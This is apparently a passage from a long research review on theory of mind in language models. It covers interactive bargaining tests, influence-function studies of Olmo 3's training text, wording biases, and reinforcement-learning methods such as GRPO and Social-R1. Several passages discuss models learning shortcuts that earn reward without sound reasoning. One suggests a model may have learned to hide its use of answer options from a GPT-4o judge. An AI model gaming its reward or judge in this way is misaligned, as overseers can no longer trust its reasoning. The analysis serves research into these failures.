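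Even with separate models, a high score may reflect a pleasant manner more than insight into the other character. The judge sees what a character says and has to guess how well that character understood the other side. Being polite, giving reasons and offering a compromise works in many of these conversations, whatever the other character secretly wants, and works particularly well if the other character is a cooperative language model.

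*Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* describes an experiment in which a persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing the right information. Which information was right depended on what the target already knew about the proposals and which outcomes the target valued. When the target was a bot that made only rational inferences, models excelled if they knew these things in advance, but did worse than chance if they had to find them out by asking. Yet when the targets were people, models were more persuasive than human persuaders. They could evidently persuade people without the careful questioning that the bot required.

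Agents can also reach agreements that are bad for the people they represent. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (unrelated to the similarly named test with video-game clips), agents arrange meetings and make deals for a user. They usually completed the task, but often accepted inconvenient times or poor terms. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped, but not enough.

*AgentSense* (2024) instead scores whether characters achieve their goals separately from whether they can work out each other's private information. In one office conversation, Emily fails to achieve all her goals and also can't guess what Jordan has in mind. If a character succeeded without being able to guess, that would suggest the goal score was measuring something other than the ability to infer what others are thinking. But asking Emily about Jordan afterwards again tests whether she can describe Jordan's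 mental state, so it can't show whether she used what she knew during the conversation.

### Changing only the hidden state

A stronger test would be to change only what the other person privately believes or wants and check whether the model's behaviour changes appropriately. This is similar to editing one word in a story, but in an interactive setting.

Take two buyers who make the same opening offer for a bicycle. One has noted down a top price of £60, the other £90. Here is how three invented sellers might do:

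| Seller | Buyer with a limit of £60 | Buyer with a limit of £90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always settles for £55 | £55 | £55 | £110 |
| Always holds out for £85 | no deal | £85 | £85 |
| Finds out roughly how high the buyer will go | £55 | £85 | £140 |

The first and third sellers both complete every deal, and a judge might find the first more pleasant. Only the third treats the two buyers differently, which is the evidence that she has learned something about them.

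The buyers' hidden limits have to affect how they respond to questions and offers, or no seller could tell them apart. A good test also needs a version in which the seller knows the limit from the start, as in the persuasion experiment. If she still settles for £55 with both buyers, her problem is using the information, not finding it. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the buyer's name, should not change the price.

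Riemer and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a task requires adapting to a partner. They take the best strategy against one partner, use it with another, and calculate the average regret. In Rock, Paper, Scissors against players who each repeat a single move, the average regret is 1 per round, so adapting is essential. If one friendly strategy works well with nearly everyone, the regret is close to 0, and even a perfect score is weak evidence that a model understands its partner.

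True vs False Belief meets much of this standard, because the model should tell B about the object only when B's belief is wrong. But the model can work out that belief from a complete list of visible events. In the persuasion experiment, the persuader has to ask the right questions first, which is closer to ordinary social life. Experimenters can run the same kind of test with human partners by giving them a private price limit and paying them according to the deal they reach.

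## What pretraining text contributes

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training and uses websites, books, scientific papers and program code. Later stages, together called post-training, train the model to follow instructions and sometimes to reason at length. A model probably learns different things about people from a support forum than from a computer manual, and researchers have begun to measure which kinds of text contribute to which abilities.

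### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training document changed a model's answer to one question. Retraining the model without each document would measure this directly, but doing so for millions of documents would take far too much compute, so the estimate uses gradients. A document's gradient describes how to change the model's weights to make that document easier to predict. If the same changes would also make the right answer more likely, the document probably helped.

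One recent version, TrackStar, scores document d for question q as

s(d, q) = Σₖ gₖ(d) · gₖ(q),

where gₖ is a compressed gradient for part k of the network, scaled to length 1. Each product is 1 if the document and the question push that part's weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* found that a training document's influence drops almost to zero when its key phrases appear in the opposite order. A high influence score can therefore reflect a document's wording as well as its subject. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared simple maths problems with factual questions in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the maths problems, the models drew on documents that explained or applied a similar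 procedure. A question about why somebody apologised has no standard procedure, so it is less obvious which documents would help.

### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech studied Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters from the research institute Ai2. They needed a model whose training text is public, and few models qualify, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning*.

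Olmo 3's training text contains about 1.26 billion different documents. A classifier sorted most of them into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 categories, such as question-and-answer forum posts about social life. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in all. They averaged the influence scores within each category because scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret.

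They did this for four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA describes everyday situations and asks about people's motives and reactions. ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of a test called MMLU cover knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology (STEM). The table gives the influence of all technical documentation and of one small category, literature in the "customer support" format:

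| Test | Documentation, all topics | Literature, customer support |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +0.4 | +16.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | +2.0 | −1.9 |
| MMLU, social sciences | +2.4 | −7.3 |
| MMLU, STEM | +2.3 | −5.8 |

Each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average category for that test, so a negative score does not necessarily mean that the text hurt performance.

Performance on SocialIQA depended more on literature, customer support, question threads and text about social life, while performance on the other three tests depended more on expository text such as documentation and academic papers. Across the 576 categories, SocialIQA's scores correlated with those of the other tests at 0.06 to 0.22, compared with 0.53 or more among the other three. Even performance on the social science questions depended on much the same text as performance on the STEM questions, so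 knowing facts about society and reasoning about people seem to depend on different kinds of training text.

Most of literature's effect comes from its one category in the table, short book-club questions and answers. Averaged over the 24 formats, literature scored 1.09 higher for SocialIQA than for the other three tests. The book-club category scored 16.0 for SocialIQA and averaged −5.0 on the other tests, so it contributed (16.0 + 5.0) / 24, or about 0.87, of this difference. The creative-writing format, which includes novels and short stories, showed no clear difference between the tests.

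Mental-state words aren't especially common in the book-club text, either. It has 6.2 per thousand, compared with 5.1 in the whole sample. Second-person pronouns ("you") are about three times as common as usual. The text may help because it is conversational, or because its short questions and answers resemble those in SocialIQA.

These scores also measure influence per document, and the book-club category contains only about 34,000 documents. When the researchers accounted for the amount of text, technical and tutorial categories contributed most to SocialIQA. Ai2 rightly warns against concluding from the study that adding more literature will improve social reasoning.

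### Unlearning selected documents

To test their estimates, Matlin and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to unlearn some of the documents, making it worse at predicting them while keeping it good at predicting other text. They stopped once the documents were as hard for the model to predict as scrambled versions had been for the original model.

For each topic, the researchers compared the 200 documents that had most influence on a test with random documents on the same topic, and repeated the comparison three times. The original model scored 80.3 percent on SocialIQA. Across all 24 topics, unlearning the influential documents lowered this score by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones (95 percent interval 1.3 to 2.2). Ai2 reports an effect in the same direction for the topic of literature. The difference was about 0.2 points on each MMLU test and −0.3 on ARC-Challenge.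 The original paper describes the two sets of documents as equal in size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a later summary by the same team, reports 1,000 random documents for every 200 influential ones.

The effect is small, and SocialIQA scores may be easy to disturb. When the researchers unlearned documents chosen for their influence on ARC in another experiment, the ARC-Challenge score fell by only 0.3 points on average, but the SocialIQA score fell by 1.8. Comparing SocialIQA's influential documents with documents influential for another test, instead of with random ones, would show more clearly whether the damage is specific to social reasoning.

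SocialIQA also covers only part of social reasoning, since its questions are mostly about what people typically want or feel and rarely require working out who saw what. Matlin and colleagues calculated influence scores for six other tests of social, moral or linguistic understanding, including ToMBench. The 20 most influential categories for SocialIQA contained slightly more social vocabulary than average, but those for the other six tests contained less. Documentation about politics and health helped on all six. The contrast between conversational and expository text may therefore be due partly to the choice of SocialIQA as the test.

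One smaller experiment does separate two kinds of social skill. Unlearning text about social life lowered Olmo 3's accuracy on ToMBench questions about hints, faux pas and non-literal remarks by 12 points on the main measure. The same unlearning had no clear effect on first-order false-belief questions, and unlearning science text had no clear effect on the questions about hints and faux pas. This would make sense if false-belief questions mainly require tracking who saw what, while the others require knowing how people talk to each other. But the result comes from only three question types and three training runs, and some scores were too close to a limit to reliably show a change.

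### Code and closed states

Program code is full of states that can be worked out from the text alone. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared pairs of models that were the same except that one had received additional training. Models with a lot of extra code training were better at tracking changes to objects described in ordinary English. Extra maths training had no consistent benefit, even though maths is also highly structured, and neither did training models to be more useful to people.

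A likely reason is that code often comes with its results, such as the printed values that helped a small transformer follow swaps. But Siems and colleagues trained a 280-million-parameter transformer from scratch on sessions with arbitrary rearrangements, and it failed to learn the task even with print statements. So training on code doesn't guarantee that a model learns to track state.

Siems and colleagues also mention tasks in which a model sees a program's output and has to work out the input. This resembles inferring a motive from an action, except that the program determines which inputs are possible.

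It is less clear whether code also improves answers about people's beliefs. Sahin and colleagues transferred the "out of date" signal from Python code to belief stories, which suggests that code could help. Matlin and colleagues' study can't settle the question because they left the dedicated collections of code and maths out of their sample.

### "Thinks" and "goes to get"

Pretraining also teaches a model what tends to follow certain words. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects answers to false-belief questions in 17 open models from six families. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The first character either sees the move (true belief) or misses it (false belief), and the story ends with either "John thinks the wine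 is in the" or "John goes to get the wine from the". The versions also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the first or the last one.

The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places as the next words. Across the 17 models, "thinks" improved performance on false beliefs and harmed it on true beliefs, while "goes to get" did the reverse. These are the percentages of correct answers for OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model family, at the end of pretraining:

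| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

When the sentence used "thinks", the 13-billion model named the object's old place in 94 percent of the false-belief stories, where that was correct, and in 81 percent of the true-belief ones, where it was wrong. What the character had seen therefore changed its answers by only 13 percentage points. With "goes to get", the figures were 54 and 10 percent, a difference of 44 points. The effect of what the character had seen was also larger with "goes to get" in the 32-billion model, but not in the 7-billion model. The false-belief stories alone would have suggested that "thinks" improved every model's theory of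 mind.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use "thinks". Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or that Alex is wrong. Models may have learned to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs, and earlier research found that the word affects people's answers in a similar way. But the other wording, "goes to get the wine from the", may favour the wine's real location by suggesting that John succeeds. The experiment compares only these two wordings, so it can't show how much each contributes to the effect.

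Larger models generally did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Instruction tuning partly corrected the errors on false beliefs with "goes to get", but training for reasoning made those errors worse and also lowered true-belief scores. The researchers measured the probability of an immediate answer, so the reasoning models couldn't write a trace first. The result therefore shows that reasoning training strengthened biases in the models' immediate answers, which a trace might still correct. Traces don't always correct them, since o3-mini's true-belief scores fell at higher reasoning effort.

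#### How the habit develops

Ai2 also published intermediate versions of OLMo 2, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could follow the effect through training. They tested 50 versions of each model size from pretraining. True-belief and false-belief scores moved apart before any instruction tuning, and smaller models ended up better at true beliefs and larger ones better at false beliefs. They checked that the test stories did not appear in the training text, so the models can't have memorised them.

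OLMo 2 passed 80 percent on a grammar test after 0.05 percent of its training text, but it needed 12.5 percent of the text to beat chance on false-belief stories. The paper describes this as about 25 times longer, although its own percentages give a factor of 250. Grammar scores then stayed stable, while false-belief scores kept fluctuating. Learning grammar early may be necessary for understanding these stories, but it isn't sufficient.

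#### Steering with "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then intervened on the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They subtracted the activations for "goes to get" from those for "thinks" in otherwise identical stories to find a direction associated with the change of wording. For each story, they calculated the direction from the other 11 stories, so it couldn't contain information about that story.

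The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the direction to "goes to get" stories raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs, much as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and also improved true-belief answers in stories that contained "thinks". However, adding the direction to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model's score was already close to perfect. These results are good evidence that the difference in wording causes the shift in answers, whichever of the two wordings is mainly responsible.

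Pretraining thus seems to give models both broad knowledge of how people behave and habits tied to particular words, and the two are hard to separate. People often use "thinks" to introduce a mistaken belief, and a model that predicts text well should learn this pattern. The habit becomes a problem when it outweighs a plain statement that John watched somebody move the wine. The many published versions of the Sally and Anne story may strengthen it, since they usually end with someone looking in the wrong place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pretraining models on text without such stories, which would show how much of the habit comes from psychologists' tests and how much from everyday language.

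## Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers

After pretraining, developers can train a model further on stories and questions whose answers they already know. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model write its own reasoning and answer. The model is rewarded when a simple rule confirms that the answer is right. Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning, which has helped make the method popular in mathematics and programming. Since 2025, studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether it teaches theory of mind, largely because they trained models on different questions.

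### Learning from several attempts

Most of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that first became known for training models in mathematics. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ. GRPO compares this reward with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

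Zhong and colleagues give one point for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections, and another for a correct answer. Suppose a model answers four times where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks the pear is. The right answer is the blue crate. The attempts below are invented:

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that Aiden left before Isabella moved the pear | blue crate | 2 | +0.90 |
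| Supposes that Aiden must like crates | blue crate | 2 | +0.90 |
| Goes by where the pear really is | red treasure chest | 1 | −0.30 |
| Rambles and never marks an answer | none | 0 | −1.51 |

The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The second attempt gets the same reward as the first, although its reasoning is nonsense. Such reasoning will usually fail on other questions, but a shortcut that works on nearly all the training questions gets about as much reward as sound reasoning.

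If all four attempts had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *ZenGen* (2026), a larger project that trains models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, therefore revises questions that its model always answers correctly. It also revises those that the model can still answer without seeing the story or the question.

The full formula also limits the size of each update. If ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, training maximises the average of

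min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ),

where clip keeps ρᵢ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, for example, there is no further benefit in making a good attempt more than 20 percent likelier in one update. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Zhong and colleagues found this unnecessary for text.

### Conflicting results in 2025

In April 2025, Yi-Long Lu and colleagues reported large gains in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. Of these, 2,000 were new Hi-ToM-style questions up to the third order, and the rest came from ExploreToM, without its lopsided yes-or-no questions. The researchers kept 600 new fourth-order questions for testing. These are the percentages of correct answers for the smallest model and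 for a 7-billion-parameter version that accepts very long inputs:

| Test | 0.5B untrained | 0.5B reinforcement | 0.5B supervised | 7B untrained | 7B reinforcement | 7B supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 30.3 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 40.7 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| New fourth-order questions | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| ToMi | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| ExploreToM, rewritten as fuller stories | 55.0 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 41.5 | 77.2 | 75.6 |

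Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning for the larger model, even though it trained the model only on the answers. For the smallest model, supervised fine-tuning did clearly better than reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM and ToMi.

The reasoning also deteriorated in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, which Lu and colleagues call reasoning collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88 percent shorter, while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41 to 79 percent.

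The larger model's reasoning was more useful. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5 to 91.8 percent when the researchers gave it this reasoning. Accuracy was still 77.3 percent when they removed the last sentence, which usually states the answer. Earlier sentences may also reveal the answer, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini learned from the reasoning itself.

Outside theory of mind, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on a test of school maths problems to almost zero, while reinforcement learning left them about the same. The supervised models had probably learned to answer immediately, which makes mistakes in arithmetic more likely.

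#### Seven training mixtures

Three months later, Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, reported that such gains did not carry over to other tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, which makes seven models, with 900 questions from each dataset. They used REINFORCE++, which is similar to GRPO but compares each reward with those in the whole training batch. The models then answered questions from all three datasets and two kinds of question that none of them had trained on:

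| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (new) | FANToM lists (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model improved greatly on the tasks it was trained on but barely improved on others. On OpenToM, the seven models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent, about the same as the untrained model.

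The questions in the last column are about the same kind of conversation as the FANToM training questions, but the model has to list everyone who knows a fact or could answer a question. A model that had worked out who knew what should be able to do this. The large gain on FANToM's ordinary questions may also be partly superficial. The untrained model got only 27 percent of these two-option questions right, well below chance, so training may have mostly reversed a bias.

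#### Why fourth-order questions became easier

Sarangi and Salam also trained models on selected orders of Hi-ToM questions:

| Orders in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen, and worst on the simplest ones. Sarangi and Salam take this as a sign that it had learned a pattern in the stories instead of how to reason about beliefs.

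That pattern might be to name the object's location around the time the first people left. In the pear story, that location is the blue suitcase, which is the right answer for three of the five first-order beliefs but for 318 of the 320 fourth-order ones. A model that always answered this way would therefore do very well on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones, much like the model trained only on fourth-order questions. Lu and colleagues' larger model similarly scored 10 points higher on the new fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole.

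The two studies therefore disagree less than their main results suggest. Lu and colleagues found transfer to ToMi, whose program-generated stories closely resemble Hi-ToM's. Sarangi and Salam found no transfer to OpenToM, which has longer, more natural stories and asks, for example, how full or accessible a character thinks a container is. But both studies trained models only on datasets that later failed Zhong and colleagues' audit for shortcuts, so neither could show the effect of better training data.

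### Training on audited questions

To measure the harm that shortcuts do, Zhong and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with reasoning, and reinforcement learning with immediate answers. All three raised its ExploreToM score from 62.0 percent to 94–96 percent but lowered its Hi-ToM score from 43.6 percent to 34–35 percent. The model that Sarangi and Salam trained on ExploreToM had shown a similar decline on Hi-ToM.

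On this dataset, the version with reasoning scored slightly lower than the other two. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters also did as well as the one with 7 billion, perhaps because both could easily learn a shortcut. Language models rated how logical the traces were on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average rating fell from 4.5 before training to 1.0 after.

One model trained on Hi-ToM, for example, was asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks some beans are, as part of an even longer chain of beliefs. The model worked out where Jack believed the beans were, then put the other names in front of that answer without considering what Nathan or Emma had seen.

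The order of the methods changed on OpenToM, which had passed the audit:

| OpenToM questions | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement, immediate answer | Reinforcement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 50.7 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| Second-order | 45.7 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 87.7 |
| Attitudes | 36.0 | 65.0 | 36.0 | 76.0 |
| All | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |

AutoToM reached 56.9 percent with the same model and no training. Reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by 6 points overall, and the whole advantage came from second-order beliefs and attitudes.

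Reinforcement learning without reasoning did not improve answers about attitudes. Without those questions, its score would have been almost the same as that of supervised fine-tuning (85.8 against 86.2 percent). One possible reason is that a model answering immediately gives nearly the same answer on every attempt. All attempts in the group then earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains the model on the right answer directly. Reasoning may help reinforcement learning by making the attempts more varied.

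The supervised model was trained only on the correct answers and answered without reasoning. Zhong and colleagues chose this because good written reasoning is expensive to collect, so they did not compare reinforcement learning with imitating good reasoning. *ZenGen* first trains models to imitate reasoning traces from stronger models, then applies GRPO. Its models improve over their base models on five tests, but that overall result can't show how much each stage contributes.

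#### New orders, settings and datasets

Zhong and colleagues also tested their models on material that differed from the training questions:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first-order | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, first-order | ToMATO, second-order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM | OpenToM in hospitals, museums and airports | 46.3 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
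| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

The first row is the best evidence that the model learned something about nested beliefs. Training on first-order questions alone improved its performance on second-order questions about two thirds as much as training on both orders did. The model also did almost as well on stories set in airports and other new settings as on stories set in homes, while the supervised model lost about 7 points.

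Transfer to other datasets was much weaker. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by only 3 points, compared with more than 22 from training on ToMATO itself. The gain on ExploreToM was larger, but that test has known shortcuts.

Dataset quality explains most of the dispute. The same researchers, using the same model, found that reasoning slightly hurt performance on a flawed dataset and clearly helped on a better one. Sarangi and Salam's negative result therefore applies to the datasets they used and doesn't show that small models can't learn a more general skill.

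The results don't show that reinforcement learning produces such a skill, either. A stronger test would repeat Sarangi and Salam's design, but train on several audited datasets and test on a completely different one. Zhong and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and could not find suitable data for beliefs above the second order. They also acknowledge that answering questions about beliefs differs from acting on them.

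### Rewarding the reasoning itself

About half of the trained model's genuine mistakes came from losing track of a person or object, for instance by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. Zhong and colleagues added a reward for correctly stating whose belief each level of a question is about and who or what that belief concerns. This raised the score by 1.4 points on OpenToM and 1.9 on ToMATO. Because the wording of the question determines these roles, a program can check them more easily than it can check whether the model has understood why somebody told a lie.

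*Social-R1* (March 2026) uses language models to judge such reasoning. It mainly targets reasoning in which a model first picks an option and then looks for details in the story to justify it. This resembles the option matching that Gong and colleagues found in reasoning models.

One story is about Grimmo, a robot in an underground world with glowing fungi, who has never seen the sky or a human. He stretches out his arms and spins like a top or a dancer. The options for what he might be imitating are a cloud, a planet, a dancer and a mushroom spinning in the wind. The official answer is the mushroom, since he can't have seen the other three. A model trained only on correct answers started with the options and leaned towards the dancer because the story mentioned one.

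#### ToMBench-Hard

This question comes from ToMBench-Hard, a collection of 800 multiple-choice questions that a researcher and a psychology student wrote to mislead models that use shortcuts. In another question, Mary moves a hammer from the top of a transparent box into the box while Mike is away. When Mike returns, he can see the hammer through the box, so a model that applies the usual false-belief pattern answers wrongly.

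People answered 89 percent of the questions correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 61 percent and o3 59 percent. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 of the questions and kept the other 100 for testing.

#### The reward formula

Social-R1 uses GRPO with five attempts per question and this reward:

R = R_format × [w₁ × R_answer + τ × (w₂ × R_structure + w₃ × R_content)] × R_length

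| Term | What earns a high value | What assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| R_format | reasoning and answer in separate marked sections | a simple rule |
| R_answer | the correct option | the answer key |
| R_structure | reasoning that goes through four stages in order | GPT-4o |
| R_content | stages that fit the story and the characters' states of mind | a reward model based on Qwen3-4B |
| R_length | moderate length and little repetition | a formula |

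The four stages come from a psychological theory of how people process social information. The model should first pick out the relevant cues, then interpret what they reveal about people's minds, then identify their goals, and only then choose a response. GPT-4o lowers the score if the reasoning mentions the options too early, skips a stage or keeps returning to an earlier one.

The weight of the correct answer, w₁, is 2. The weights w₂ and w₃ start at 1 and grow during training, so that early training emphasizes correct answers. The constant τ scales both rewards for reasoning.

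The length term is the product of two factors. For reasoning of length L, the first is

σ((L − 400) / 50) × σ((2,500 − L) / 50),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). It is close to 1 at a length of 1,000, exactly 0.5 at 400 and only 0.12 at 300. The second factor is 1 if at most 10 percent of the reasoning consists of repeated phrases. For a larger share ρ, it is e^(−8(ρ − 0.1)), or 0.45 at 20 percent.

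Because R_length multiplies the rest of the reward, a correct answer with very little reasoning receives almost no reward. This removes the incentive for the reasoning collapse that Lu and colleagues saw in their small models.

R_content required a separate training process. OpenAI's o3 received each story with its correct answer and wrote a reference analysis for every stage. GPT-5 then scored thousands of other traces against these analyses. The researchers used the scores to make 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning, and trained the reward model on them. In the most important pairs, both traces reached the right answer but one contained bad reasoning.

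#### Results on eight tests

These are the scores for the 8-billion model, in percent, with DeepSeek-R1 for comparison. The third column shows a version that trained without the rewards for structure, content and length:

| Test | Untrained | Answer reward only | All rewards | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 61.8 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| ToMBench-Hard, test questions | 39.8 | 50.4 | 62.8 | 44.4 |
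| SocialIQA | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| SimpleToM | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 | 71.9 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 69.7 |
| Published average | 58.8 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 70.7 |

Rewarding correct answers alone produced about four fifths of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement and about half of the 4-billion-parameter model's. The smaller model rose from 58.2 to 63.3 percent with the answer reward and to 68.8 percent with all the rewards, so supervising the reasoning may matter more for smaller models.

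The gains from only 700 training questions are impressive, but the largest is among the hardest to interpret. With the answer reward alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SimpleToM questions about whether the character had behaved reasonably rose from 34 to 99 percent. SimpleToM's main characters are always unaware of the problem, so a model could do extremely well there just by learning to assume ignorance.

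Most of the further gain from the other rewards came from ToMBench-Hard and Hi-ToM. The published ToMBench-Hard score weights six abilities equally, but one of them has only seven test questions, so a single answer can change the total by more than 2 points. Of the 100 questions in the test, the model got 56 right with the answer reward and 68 with all rewards. The difference is promising, but 100 questions are too few to measure it precisely.

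The researchers also removed the rewards one at a time. Without the length reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's traces became about 250 percent longer and its Hi-ToM score fell from 70.8 to 62.7 percent. But whichever reward they removed, its average over all eight tests was between 70.1 and 70.4 percent, barely above the 70.0 percent for the answer reward alone. Either the three rewards work only in combination, or some of these differences are due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter model's results support the rewards more clearly. It kept part of the benefit when one reward was missing, and lost most without the content reward.

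### The judge's standard

A model rewarded for good social reasoning learns to produce whatever reasoning its judge scores highly. *Social-R1* reports that its reward model agreed with human experts on 175 of 200 pairs of reasoning traces, where guessing would give about 100. This is reasonable evidence that the reward model can recognise better reasoning on these questions. It doesn't establish that people should always reason in four stages, or that experts with a different background would prefer the same traces.

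The reward model's training also works against its purpose. Because o3 knew the correct answer when it wrote the model analyses, it could reason backwards from the answer, which is the habit Social-R1 is supposed to remove. Giving o3 the answer was understandable, since it gets about 4 in 10 of these questions wrong by itself. But if the answer key is wrong, the reward model can learn to favor reasoning that supports the wrong answer.

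One of the published examples may contain such an error. Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her elderly mother prefers museums and historic districts. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the question is where they will most likely go. The official answer is a tour of museums and heritage sites, although the story doesn't mention Ethan's tastes. In a similar question, a lawyer invites a painter to an event, and the right answer is an art gallery, which suits the guest. The writers may have meant to describe Ethan's preferences in the first story instead of the mother's.

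DeepSeek-R1 chose a trek in the rainforest, which *Social-R1* presents as a failure, though it seems at least as sensible as the official answer, a museum tour. The paper's own model chose the museum tour. It first assumed that the trip was a compromise between Isabella's interests and her mother's, then argued that the tour would also let her pursue her passion for eco-tourism. This reasoning looks very much like it was constructed to fit the official answer.

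The full version of the trained model rarely mentioned the options before the end of its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and the version trained with only the answer reward often referred to them more than five times in the first stage. But GPT-4o penalised early mentions during training, so the model may have learned to avoid writing about the options while still using them. A better test would hide the options until the model had finished reasoning, as Gong and colleagues did with Think-to-Match.

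People also checked the reasoning more directly, on 80 questions from the eight tests. They accepted the full model's interpretation of the social cues on 77.5 percent of the questions, compared with 71.3 percent for a version trained without the content reward. This supports the idea that the reward improves the reasoning, but the difference is only five questions.

*ZenGen* uses a judge only for questions without an answer key, such as open-ended analyses, and checks other answers by rule. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with GRPO, using neither an answer key of labelled mental states nor a judge of the reasoning. The model proposes several possible goals or beliefs, with a probability for each, and is rewarded when these make the person's observed actions likely, much as in inverse planning. A planner or another language model still has to estimate what a person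 with a given goal would do.

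## Training through interaction with other agents

Training a model to answer questions about a story requires an answer key, but a model that bargains with another agent can learn from the outcome, without anyone writing down what the other agent believes or wants. If the other agent's beliefs and goals determine the outcome, a model that infers them gets more reward than one that doesn't, so training should gradually favour tracking them.

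### When tracking a partner pays

Take the three bicycle sellers again, whose buyers have a private limit of either £60 or £90. If a share p of all buyers has the higher limit, these are the sellers' average takings per buyer:

| Seller | Formula | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always settles for £55 | 55 | £55.00 | £55.00 |
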